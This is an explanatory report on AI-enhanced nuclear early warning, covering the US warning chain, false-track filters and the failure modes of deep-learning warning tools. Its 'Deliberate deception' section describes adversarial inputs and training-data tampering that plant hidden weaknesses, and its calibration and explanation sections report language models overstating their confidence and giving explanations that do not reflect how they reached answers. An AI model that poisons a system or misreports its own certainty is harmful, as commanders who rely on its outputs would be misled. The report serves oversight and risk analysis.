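# Technological literacy and independent oversight for leaders who rely on AI in nuclear early warning

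## What is AI-enhanced early warning, and who depends on it?

A nuclear early warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and people that detects a missile attack, or preparations for one, and reports it to commanders and political leaders. It is one part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning, decide what to do and send orders to nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the United States alone has more than 200 separate NC3 systems, many of which also serve conventional forces.

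Computers have sorted the data in early-warning systems since the 1950s, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. Militaries now want software that learns patterns from examples, including through deep learning, which uses many-layered networks of simple calculations. In AI-enhanced early warning, such software recognises objects in images, filters out false signals, merges data from different sensors or summarises intelligence reports before the information reaches a person. The leader who receives the result may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

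### How a warning reaches the president

The US warning chain has the fullest public record. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, a nonpartisan think tank, traces it from sensor to president. The chain starts with the infrared satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which detect the intense heat a ballistic missile gives off while its engines burn (the boost phase) and send the data to the ground. Hays expects SBIRS to supply the first indication of a ballistic missile attack. An older constellation, the Defense Support Program, had done this work since 1970. The Space Force had retired the constellation's last two satellites by October 2026, as Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

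Large ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California track missiles later in flight, after the engines have stopped, and another in North Dakota adds precise tracking over the Arctic. The United States wants two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, to detect the same event before it treats a warning as confirmed. Specialists call this dual phenomenology, and the Department of Defense issued guidance on it after false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The practice takes time because a radar cannot confirm a launch until the missile has climbed into its field of view.

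The first people in the chain are the crews of Mission Delta 4, a Space Force unit in Colorado. The unit operates three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to Space Operations Command, its parent organisation. *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll's written answers to the Senate as nominee to lead US Strategic Command, describes how the commands above the crews divide the work. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) issues the warning for North America, Space Command manages the sensors worldwide, and Strategic Command, which runs nuclear operations, also assesses missile threats.

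If the data look serious, the commands and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon begin a series of secure conference calls. The early calls assess the warning. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the president's principal military adviser. Each call follows a script so that information moves quickly and someone records the decisions. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide, always close by, carries the war plans and communications equipment, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card. A final conference oversees the sending of any order.

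An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and a submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missile may leave only a few. Hays gives these totals without dividing them among the steps, and any fixed division would mislead, because the split depends on where the missile is launched and which sensors it passes. The president has a good deal less than the total time to decide, because detection, radar confirmation, assessment and the early conferences come first, and the order then needs time to reach the forces.

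The importance of those minutes also depends on policy. A government that intends to retaliate before the incoming warheads land has to act on the warning itself, while one prepared to absorb the attack first can wait for physical proof. The United States is deliberately ambiguous about its position, and its plans contain elements of both approaches.

### Warning before launch and warning after it

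Early warning in the broader sense also covers the period before a missile is launched. *Preemptive Discussions* (Anand, Arias and colleagues, 2021) separates a pre-launch phase, in which states use intelligence and surveillance to monitor the readiness of other countries' nuclear forces, from the boost phase and the later stages of flight.

Post-launch warning involves detecting a missile and working out where it is going, while pre-launch warning requires analysts to infer another government's intentions from signs such as mobile missiles leaving their bases, changes in alert levels or unusual communications. Hays describes a hypothetical crisis based on such evidence, in which Russian forces disperse their mobile missiles, satellites register ambiguous heat consistent with launch preparations, and the US system moves to its most sensitive posture although nobody has fired anything. Radar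 cannot settle whether an attack is coming at this stage because there is no missile in flight to track, so pre-launch warning has no close equivalent to the cross-check that protects post-launch warning.

Both kinds of warning can fail by raising an alarm when there is no attack or preparation for one (a false positive), or by missing an attack or preparation that is under way (a false negative).

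Some officers see the largest gain from AI in pre-launch warning. Correll, by then head of Strategic Command, argued that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, accepts that AI may be good at detecting launches but argues that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires understanding the political and military context, which the software may lack. Her point is even stronger before a launch, when most of the evidence is context.

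### Written rules and learned patterns

Early warning has used automation since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and track aircraft. The first missile warning radars relied on automatic signal processing to filter out clutter, and by the 1970s the Defense Support Program satellites automatically recognised infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from the background. This kind of software follows written rules, and specialists sometimes call it "classic" AI. A simplified rule might be to flag any source brighter than a set level and moving at a plausible speed for a missile. If the alarm sounds, an engineer can find the rule that triggered it.

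Machine learning software learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Engineers collect examples labeled with the right answers, say a hundred thousand recorded tracks marked "missile" or "not a missile". The program guesses the answer for each one, compares its guess with the label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this until its guesses match the labels well. In deep learning, those numbers are arranged in layers. Each layer performs a calculation on the output of the layer below, and the top layer produces the verdict, often as a score. The network may be more accurate than any rule an engineer could have devised, but it does not come with a list of reasons that a commander could read, and it can fail in ways that rule-based software does not.

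Anand and colleagues expect states to use deep learning in early warning for narrow tasks, such as recognising images and sounds, and not as a replacement for the whole system. Four uses recur in the literature:

- Image recognition, for example finding missile launchers in satellite pictures. This belongs mainly to pre-launch warning.
- Filtering false tracks, the apparent missile paths that sensors produce when they pick up something else.
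- Data fusion, which combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture.
- Summarising intelligence, where language software reduces many reports to a few paragraphs.

Agahi also suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. Finding such faults would be useful because faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms.

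### What is in use and what is on order

In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy to an unclassified workshop on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants broadly agreed AI is already part of these systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The Federation says the United States uses classic, rule-based AI, for instance to fuse warning data from several command centres, and is only "likely exploring" machine learning and deep learning. It was unclear whether the United States is considering generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. No official inventory is public, so the finding rests on the knowledge of well-placed people.

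The best documented learning system is a filter for false missile tracks that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That is about five real events a month, where "real" means an actual missile, not an attack on the United States. The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent and discarded no real event.

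This would save a lot of labour, though it would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one. The claim that no real event was lost is harder to assess, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If they were as rare as in daily operations, there would have been only about 83, and a filter that passed them all could still have a true miss rate of 3 or 4 per cent. A trial with more real launches would support a much stronger conclusion.

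Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events that operators see. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, in January 2024 that the system would mark a track as doubtful and still present it to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters to anyone supervising the tool because, if the software wrongly classifies a real missile as false, the operator can correct the mistake only if the track still appears on the screen.

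Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that Northrop Grumman planned to put the filter into operational use at SBIRS ground stations in 2025. Public confirmation that it did so is hard to find, and in November 2026 Agahi still discussed the filter's benefits conditionally. Neither the Space Force nor the company has described the filter as deep learning. A system that works from measured features such as speed and altitude could well use a simpler form of machine learning. The Space Force did accept new missile warning software in September 2025, as part of a ground system called FORGE. Space Operations Command credits that software with greater speed, accuracy and automation, but the command's announcement does not mention AI.

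The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is seeking a more ambitious tool. It invited proposals by 24 September 2026 for software to merge live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a continuous picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two seconds. The software must show its reasoning and data sources, and give each alert a confidence score. It should also find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", predict how threats will behave and attribute events to particular actors.

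DIU wants the alerts to support three ways of working. An analyst may be "in the loop", acting on each alert personally; a human may be "on the loop", watching while the process runs; or the workflow may be automated, with the output going straight to other machines. The request leaves open which of these to choose for each use. It does require vendors to give the government documentation on their algorithms and their training and test data, without which an outside examiner could do little.

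The request does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places it in the context of missile defence, where crews must decide within moments how to use scarce interceptors. But missile defence and nuclear warning are closely connected. Correll reports that Strategic Command and Space Command are working together on the requirements of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, which include the integrated system for threat warning and attack assessment. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also foresee a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control. A tool bought to aim interceptors could therefore shape what a president hears about a nuclear attack.

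Saltini and colleagues judge it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already being integrated into NC3. They cite Strategic Command's stated plans and partnerships in which OpenAI and Anthropic test their models with US nuclear weapons laboratories or the agency that oversees them. The plans are fair evidence of intent, but the partnerships are weaker evidence because they concern research and risk assessment, not warning systems. Participants in the Federation's workshop thought much of the US system was too old to support AI in operations immediately, and Hays finds no explicit US decision to put AI into the critical decision points. The US rules for certifying NC3 systems are classified, so outsiders cannot check how a learning system would meet them.

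### Other nuclear-armed states

Much more is publicly known about the structure of other countries' warning systems than about their software. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network that dates from the Cold War. China's is simpler, and Saltini and colleagues expect that China can adopt new technology faster because it has less old hardware to update. In written testimony to the US Congress, Gebara (2026) reported that China was shifting toward an "early-warning counterstrike posture", meaning that it would retaliate on warning of an attack. This account comes from a rival of China and does not concern AI, but if it is right, China's leaders will depend on their warning system more than before.

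In India and Pakistan, bodies under the prime minister hold authority over nuclear weapons, so a group of people, rather than a single president, would need to understand the warning. Both countries concentrate their command centres near the seat of government. Some states have no advanced warning satellites, and Anand and colleagues note that radar may then be the only means of detection. Because such a state cannot check one kind of sensor against the other, it has more reason to want clever software but is less able to catch the software's mistakes.

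Four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. The Federation's workshop found no agreed understanding of what human control means in practice. A human could make every decision and still rely entirely on software for the facts.

### What the tools might improve

Anand and colleagues identify three possible benefits. Better filtering and recognition could reduce false positives, and so the risk of accidental war. Better detection could reduce false negatives, which would make a surprise attack less attractive. Earlier or faster warning of a real attack could give leaders more time.

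The first two benefits trade off against each other in any given system. A filter set to discard more of the doubtful tracks will give operators fewer false alarms but will also be more likely to discard a missile. Only a more accurate system can improve both at once, so the false-track trial would be impressive if its result held up with enough real launches.

AI would add little to a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes if it only shaved seconds off data processing. Hays makes a better argument, that clearer data could spare officials some of the effort of working out what the sensors have found and leave more of the window for a longer conference among more people. Pre-launch warning might add far more time, but Anand and colleagues note that leaders could use it for pre-emption as well as for crisis diplomacy and protecting likely targets. An adversary who expects pre-emption has a reason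 to hurry. Some participants in the Federation's workshop feared a similar effect at home, with quick analysis encouraging quick decisions. They also observed that governments could gain decision time without AI.

### The people who must understand or supervise the tools

Responsibility for these tools extends well beyond the person with the launch codes. The US system shows the range.

| People | Their part | US example |
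|---|---|---|
| Operators | Judge individual tracks and alerts | Crews of Mission Delta 4 |
| Commanders | Assess whether the data amount to an attack | NORAD, Space Command, Strategic Command |
| Advisers | Explain the assessment and the options | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Leaders | Decide whether to act | The president |
| Ministers | Set policy on the use of AI and answer for it | Secretary of defense |
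| Legislators | Provide money, set limits, question officials | Congress |
| Buyers | Write requirements and choose suppliers | DIU, Space Systems Command |

Operators see the software's output directly and may learn how it tends to behave. A president hears a spoken assessment that several people have relayed, and may not know that software contributed to it. Buyers and legislators never have to respond to an alarm, but years earlier they decide whether the tool must give reasons for its output, who may inspect its training data, and whether it may pass its output to another machine. Those decisions bind everyone else. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", but it did not specify how anyone would establish that a particular tool met this standard.

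Anand and nine colleagues formed the Disruptive Technology Working Group of the Emerging Voices Network, a project of the think tank BASIC. They wrote their 2021 paper for a collection on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. They thought that deep learning could make early warning safer or more dangerous, depending on how states developed, tested and introduced it. They concluded that states should choose carefully where to use it, "must invest in technological literacy for decision-makers" and should "allow for independent oversight". They also wanted states to exchange good practice, be open about their approaches and negotiate norms. They did not specify what a president, a general or a legislator would need to know, or who could inspect some of a state's most secret systems and still be independent of the people who run them.

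## How can a deep-learning warning go wrong?

A deep-learning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack even when every part of it works as its engineers intended. Its behaviour depends on the examples they chose and the adjustments that training happened to make, and most of its characteristic failures come from these two sources.

Test results from real warning systems are mostly secret, so the public evidence comes from related technology, such as software that finds small targets in infrared images, networks that read medical scans, and language models. This evidence shows how these failures arise, but it cannot give an error rate for any nuclear warning system.

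### No recordings of a nuclear attack

No nuclear missile attack has happened, so engineers must use data from missile tests, space launches and simulations to train a network to detect one. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, warns that the shortage of launch data could make such a network less accurate. He adds that even a network with plenty of data and good test results would make occasional mistakes, because its decisions are statistical.

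The shortage matters more for some tasks than for others. A missile on a test flight gives off much the same heat as one in an attack, so a network that only has to recognise a missile plume has real examples to learn from. A mass attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, some launched from submarines in unexpected places, with decoys and with some of the warning sensors already damaged. Engineers can only simulate such an attack, and a network trained on a simulation also learns the simulation's mistakes.

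Civilian engineers have the same difficulty. *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* (2026) describes a project to train networks to recognise satellites, for which few real images were available. Computer-generated images were easy to produce in bulk but missed some of the subtler effects of light in space, so the engineers added photographs of scale models under laboratory lamps. Infrared research also relies on simulation. One dataset in the survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) has 40,650 real frames and 102,077 simulated ones. A warning team can compare a simulated launch with a real one, but it has no real attack to compare with a simulated attack.

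Pre-launch warning has the least data of all. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that there have been only a few nuclear crises to learn from. One way to work with so little data is anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity* (2025) applies the idea to satellite behaviour before military action. The method needs no examples of an attack, but it can only detect that something is unusual, which may be a military exercise rather than preparation for an attack.

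A leader who hears that software has detected signs of an attack should ask what examples of attacks it learned from and how many were real.

### Conditions that differ from the training data

A network learns whatever patterns separate the examples in its training data. Those patterns may no longer hold if the data in use are different, a problem called distribution shift. For example, an adversary might deploy a missile whose engines burn for a shorter time, sunlight might strike high cloud at a rare angle, or a detector might degrade with age. Unless engineers have added a separate check, the network will score the unfamiliar data as usual.

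Infrared detection is particularly vulnerable to changes in background. *HyTBE* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a distant target fills only a few pixels and has little shape or texture, so a network has to rely on the target's contrast with its background. Against a different background, the network may miss the same target or mistake a patch of clutter for one.

Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained 14 networks on one collection of infrared images and tested them on others. Most did much worse on the unfamiliar images. On one collection, a network called MSHNet produced 11.5 false-alarm pixels per million after training on images of the same kind, and 104.7 after training on a different collection. The share of real targets it found fell only from 93 to 90 per cent, so an operator would mainly have noticed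 the increase in false alarms.

Shift does not always do harm. On another of the collections, MSHNet gave fewer false alarms after training on foreign images than after training on that collection's own. But a good score on familiar data does not show whether shift will do harm.

Engineers are trying to build networks that cope with unfamiliar images, with mixed success. Li and colleagues designed one that found 99.6 per cent of the targets in one new collection of images but only about 87 per cent in each of two others. These public collections are small, the largest with 1,327 images, and a military would train its network on data from its own sensors, so the drop may be quite different in size in a warning system.

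A commander should know whether testers covered conditions like today's, including this type of missile, this weather and this state of the sensor. The commander should also know whether anything in the system would flag untested conditions.

### Models that pass the same test and then disagree

Engineers usually set at least some of a network's internal numbers at random before training. If they train it twice from different random starts, the two resulting networks may score equally well in testing but have learned different patterns, and the test cannot show which network learned the right one. This problem is called underspecification, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that it is common.

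In one experiment, researchers trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training. They performed similarly on a standard test set, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two versions had about equally reliable confidence scores on the four familiar camera types but differed in reliability on the new one.

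Suppose two filters for missile tracks score equally well on an archive of recorded launches. One relies mainly on how a missile accelerates. The other relies mainly on where the track begins, because nearly every launch in the archive came from a known test range or spaceport. The filters give the same results for years, until a missile rises from an empty stretch of ocean and the second filter classifies it as a false alarm.

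Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) provide a larger and more recent measurement in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 copies of a network for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs. Statistical tests could not separate the copies by accuracy, with two exceptions among the thousand. Yet the share of cases on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2 per cent for one design on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasound. The second figure sounds worse than it is, because a case counts even if only one of the 50 copies differs from the rest.

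Lockfisch and colleagues also used the disagreement to improve reliability. They ran several copies together and referred a case to a human expert when the copies disagreed. This missed some mistakes, because in some cases all the copies were wrong in the same way.

A minister or buyer could therefore ask the supplier whether a second copy of the model, trained from a different random start, would give the same answer on the cases that matter most. The supplier cannot know this if it has trained only one copy.

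### What a confidence score means

The Pentagon's request for threat-detection software requires a confidence score with every alert. If the system is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 alerts with a score of 95 per cent turn out to be correct. Most people will assume that an alert with that score has a 95 per cent chance of being right, but this is true only if the system is well calibrated.

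Ordinary training rewards a network for moving its score closer to 100 per cent on examples it already classifies correctly, so its scores can keep rising after its accuracy has stopped improving. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident for this reason. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a network that judges whether a picture contains a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 100 per cent and needed a statistical correction to make them less extreme.

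Such a correction compares past scores with what happened, so it needs cases where the answer is known. Engineers can collect these for "this is a missile", because real launches occur every month, but not for "this is a nuclear attack". Even a good correction may stop working in new conditions. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that calibration gets worse when new data differ from the training data, even when accuracy partly holds up. The score may therefore be least reliable in an unfamiliar crisis, when a leader would most want to rely on it.

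Language models can also state how confident they are, and several 2026 studies have tested this. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded them with the Brier score. This is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25 per cent confidence can expect to score 0.1875, which is better than the score of about 0.27 for someone who is right 70 per cent of the time but always claims 95 per cent confidence.

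The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. Stronger models have appeared since, but they are not necessarily well calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. On the 87 problems that proved suitable, its average estimate was 61.7 per cent, but it solved only 10.3 per cent.

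Part of that gap may come from selection, since picking the problems with the highest estimates also tends to pick the most inflated estimates. The estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking, since a solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71 per cent of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had a more discouraging result. In five of the six frontier models it tested, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

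These results suggest that calibration depends heavily on the task as well as the model. Good calibration on general questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on intelligence reports. Anyone who receives a score should ask what share of past alerts with that score, in similar conditions, proved correct. Without that record, the score deserves very little weight. The probability of an attack also depends on how rare attacks are, so even a well-calibrated score for "missile" does not give that probability.

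### Deliberate deception

An adversary may try to mislead the software. Neural networks can be misled in ways that people would not be, because they often rely on features that people do not notice. Tamburrini recalls early laboratory demonstrations in which alterations barely visible to a person led networks to classify a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. If a warning system used a network to search satellite pictures for mobile missile launchers, an adversary could try to make it miss a launcher that an analyst would recognise at once, or report launchers where there are none.

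Deception can also begin long before a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that someone who tampers with a system's training data or code could plant a weakness that stays hidden until the system is in use. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) knew of no complete defence against deceptive inputs and considered neural networks too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

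It is hard to judge how practical such an attack would be, because the demonstrations involved civilian software and everyday objects. An adversary would have to deceive a secret system through a distant sensor and would rarely learn whether the attempt had worked, though few targets would justify more effort.

Dual phenomenology offers some protection because an adversary would have to deceive both the infrared sensors and the radars. Data-fusion software could weaken that protection. If a single network merges the infrared and radar data before anyone sees them, an adversary who deceives that network can corrupt the whole assessment. Commanders should ask whether the infrared and radar data agreed before the software combined them, and who had access to the training data.

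### Explanations that may not explain

A modern language model may contain billions or trillions of internal numbers, and nobody can follow how they combine to produce a particular answer. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, says that making such models easier to interpret currently reduces their performance somewhat. Opacity makes the other failures harder to notice, though it is not an error in itself.

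Suppliers often respond by adding an explanation to the output. For an image, this may be a coloured patch over the area that supposedly mattered most. A separate calculation usually produces the patch by estimating what influenced the network, and the estimate can be wrong. Even a correct estimate can be unhelpful. Tamburrini points out that a person recognises a cat by its whiskers, ears and tail, while a network may use scattered groups of pixels that mean nothing to people.

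A language model can explain its answer fluently, but it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asking models to explain themselves did not correct their mistakes. An officer who reads a sensible explanation may feel that someone has checked the conclusion when nobody has.

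Opacity can also cause people to reject a correct warning. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who argues that a lack of transparency could make officials doubt a system's decisions in an emergency. Checking the output by hand would help with both problems, but Tamburrini notes that this could use up the minutes the software was supposed to save.

The best thing to ask for is evidence that a person can confirm without relying on the software's explanation. The Pentagon has demanded that its new tool show both its data sources and its reasoning. The sources may prove more valuable because an analyst can open and read them.

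### When the output is prose

A network that classifies images or signals gives one of a few possible answers, such as "missile" or "not a missile". Testers can compare each answer with the truth and count the false alarms and misses. Those counts may not hold under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the tests, but everyone agrees on what a mistake is.

A language model that summarises intelligence can go wrong in several ways. It may invent a fact, which specialists call hallucination or confabulation. It may also leave out a caveat, combine two separate events or give too much space to a minor report. Suppose two reports, both based on the same intercepted message, say that a missile unit "may be preparing" to leave its base, and the summary says that multiple sources indicate the unit is leaving. A reader could not tell from that sentence that the summary had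 presented a possibility as a fact and counted one source as several.

Testers can still check a sample of summaries against the original reports, but they first have to agree on what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. For example, leaving out one "may" could matter more than getting ten dates wrong. Testers also have to read the original reports, which takes time the software was meant to save.

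The shortage of attack data makes this problem more likely. Su and colleagues argue that the lack of data on nuclear crises pushes developers towards language models, which have already learned from vast amounts of general text. In the area where they have the fewest examples for testing, developers may therefore end up using the kind of software whose mistakes are hardest to count.

An adviser who receives a machine-written summary should ask which original report supports its most important sentence, and what that report's exact words were.

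### Which of these failures are new?

Warning systems without deep learning fail too. Su and colleagues trace the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to a malfunction in a partly automated warning system, decades before deep learning was practical. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based software often performs poorly in situations its developers did not foresee. Human analysts have never seen a nuclear attack either. They can be overconfident, adversaries deceive them, and they cannot always explain how they reached a judgement.

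Some measurements favour the networks. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) compared neural networks with six hand-designed methods. The hand-designed methods did not suffer from distribution shift, because they had not learned from any dataset, but they performed worse. On one collection that was new to the networks, the hand-designed methods found between 62 and 82 per cent of the targets, while the networks found between 79 and 90 per cent, mostly with fewer false alarms. The result shows that a network can be vulnerable to shift and still be the better detector. It does not prove that a military should replace its existing rules, because the hand-designed methods tested were general research methods, while the rules in a real warning satellite have had decades of refinement.

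Scarce data, unfamiliar conditions and misplaced confidence were therefore problems before deep learning, though they now take a different form. The main change is that an engineer can base a written rule on the physics of a missile and state where it should apply, but can find a network's limits only by testing it. Adversaries have always used decoys and camouflage, but they can now also deceive software with alterations that look harmless to a person, or corrupt a system through its training data. Underspecification has no real counterpart in rule-based software, because two installations of the same rules behave the same way.

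Two analysts who disagree can question each other and go back to the evidence. A military that installs the same network at every station loses some of this variety of judgment. If the network has a blind spot, every crew that uses it has the same blind spot on every shift.

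## How likely is an attack when the system reports one?

Whether to believe a warning depends on how reliable the detector is and how rare attacks are. The rarity is easy to forget when an alarm is sounding. Specialists call an event's frequency, before taking any alarm into account, its base rate. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the detector's error rates to give the probability that an alarm is real. If attacks are rare enough, most alarms from even an excellent detector will be false.

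### Bayes' rule and a worked example

In words, the probability that an alarm is real is the share of all alarms, true and false, that come from real attacks. In symbols, where P(attack | alarm) means the probability of an attack given an alarm:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

P(attack) is the probability before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior.

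The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Then:

(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

Over 100 million days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, because so many days pass without an attack. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms would be real. The Space Force's missile trackers have the same problem, receiving 1,200 false tracks for every real missile.

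An alarm that is 99 per cent likely to be false has still raised the chance of an attack almost 10,000-fold, which is ample reason to wake people up and check.

The table repeats the count for four other cases, again over 100 million days and with rounded figures.

| Case | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that a report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, calm | 99 | 10,000 | 1 per cent |
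| Two independent sensors agree, calm | 98 | 1 | 99 per cent |
| Two sensors agree but share half their false alarms, calm | 98 | 5,000 | 2 per cent |
| One sensor, crisis | 99,000 | 10,000 | 91 per cent |
| One sensor, crisis with more false alarms | 99,000 | 1,000,000 | 9 per cent |

### Why independent sensors matter

Two sensors are independent here if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. If each has the error rates above, both would raise a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 99 per cent. However, a system that waits for both misses two attacks in a hundred instead of one.

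Dual phenomenology is the practice of checking infrared data against radar data to catch false alarms. For example, solar glare may look like a missile plume in infrared satellite data, but it does not produce a matching radar track.

Two sensors of the same kind offer less protection. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted manual on missile warning that Strategic Command issued in 2011 and may since have replaced. (Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute is not the Peter Hays cited earlier.) For full coverage of a region, the manual requires two infrared satellites to view the same plume from different angles. The two views help crews locate and identify the missile, but a heat source that triggers a false report from one satellite may well trigger one from the other.

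Now suppose that when the first sensor raises a false alarm, the second repeats it half the time. The two would then agree on about 5,000 false alarms in 100 million days, and the chance that a joint report is real would be about 2 per cent. The second report adds little because it is only about twice as likely in a real attack (99 per cent) as after a false alarm from the first sensor (50 per cent). If the sensors were independent, it would be 9,900 times as likely.

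Even without an adversary, software that merges infrared and radar data could display one mistake as two confirmations. This could happen if, for example, a false infrared detection influenced how the software interpreted a faint radar return.

Richter and Tom (2026) see this danger in China. Their paper, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, identifies several studies by researchers linked to the Chinese military that used software to merge data from many sensors into one result on whether an object is a ballistic missile. Merging reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps the system working if a sensor fails and saves time. But it can make it impossible to trace the result to a particular kind of sensor, and operators short of time may rely on a high-confidence merged result instead of checking whether two separate systems agree. These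 studies show what Chinese engineers are researching, which may differ from what crews do, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot say with high confidence whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree.

One proposed remedy is to have separate software assess each type of sensor and to use the merged picture only as supporting evidence. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That should help, but only to the extent that the data differ. Two programs trained on the same contractor's simulations could share the simulations' mistakes. Similarly, when Lockfisch and colleagues tested copies of medical networks, the copies were sometimes all wrong in the same way.

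The United States will face a version of this problem as it adds cheaper satellites in larger numbers. Hays notes that a report from SBIRS, the current constellation of infrared satellites, might be enough by itself to wake the president, and asks how much weight to give lower-quality data from satellites that have not passed nuclear certification. Adding more satellites will not answer that question if they all depend on the same software.

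### What changes in a crisis

An attack is more likely in a crisis, so an alarm is more likely to be real, even though the sensor is no more accurate. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 1,000, a report from the single sensor in the example is about 91 per cent likely to be real.

But a crisis can also produce more false alarms. Hayes reports that crews at Buckley, the base in Colorado that receives the infrared data, may see between 6 and 20 missiles in a quiet shift, while recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. Under the 2011 manual, operators in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce this safeguard to one action in a crisis.

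If false alarms rise to 1 day in 100, the chance that a reported attack is real falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. A commander who allowed for the greater danger of attack but not for the extra false alarms would overestimate the chance of an attack tenfold. A matching report from a second, independent sensor would raise the chance back to about 91 per cent, even if that sensor gave just as many false alarms. A second sensor is therefore especially valuable in a crisis, when governments may be most tempted to act without it.

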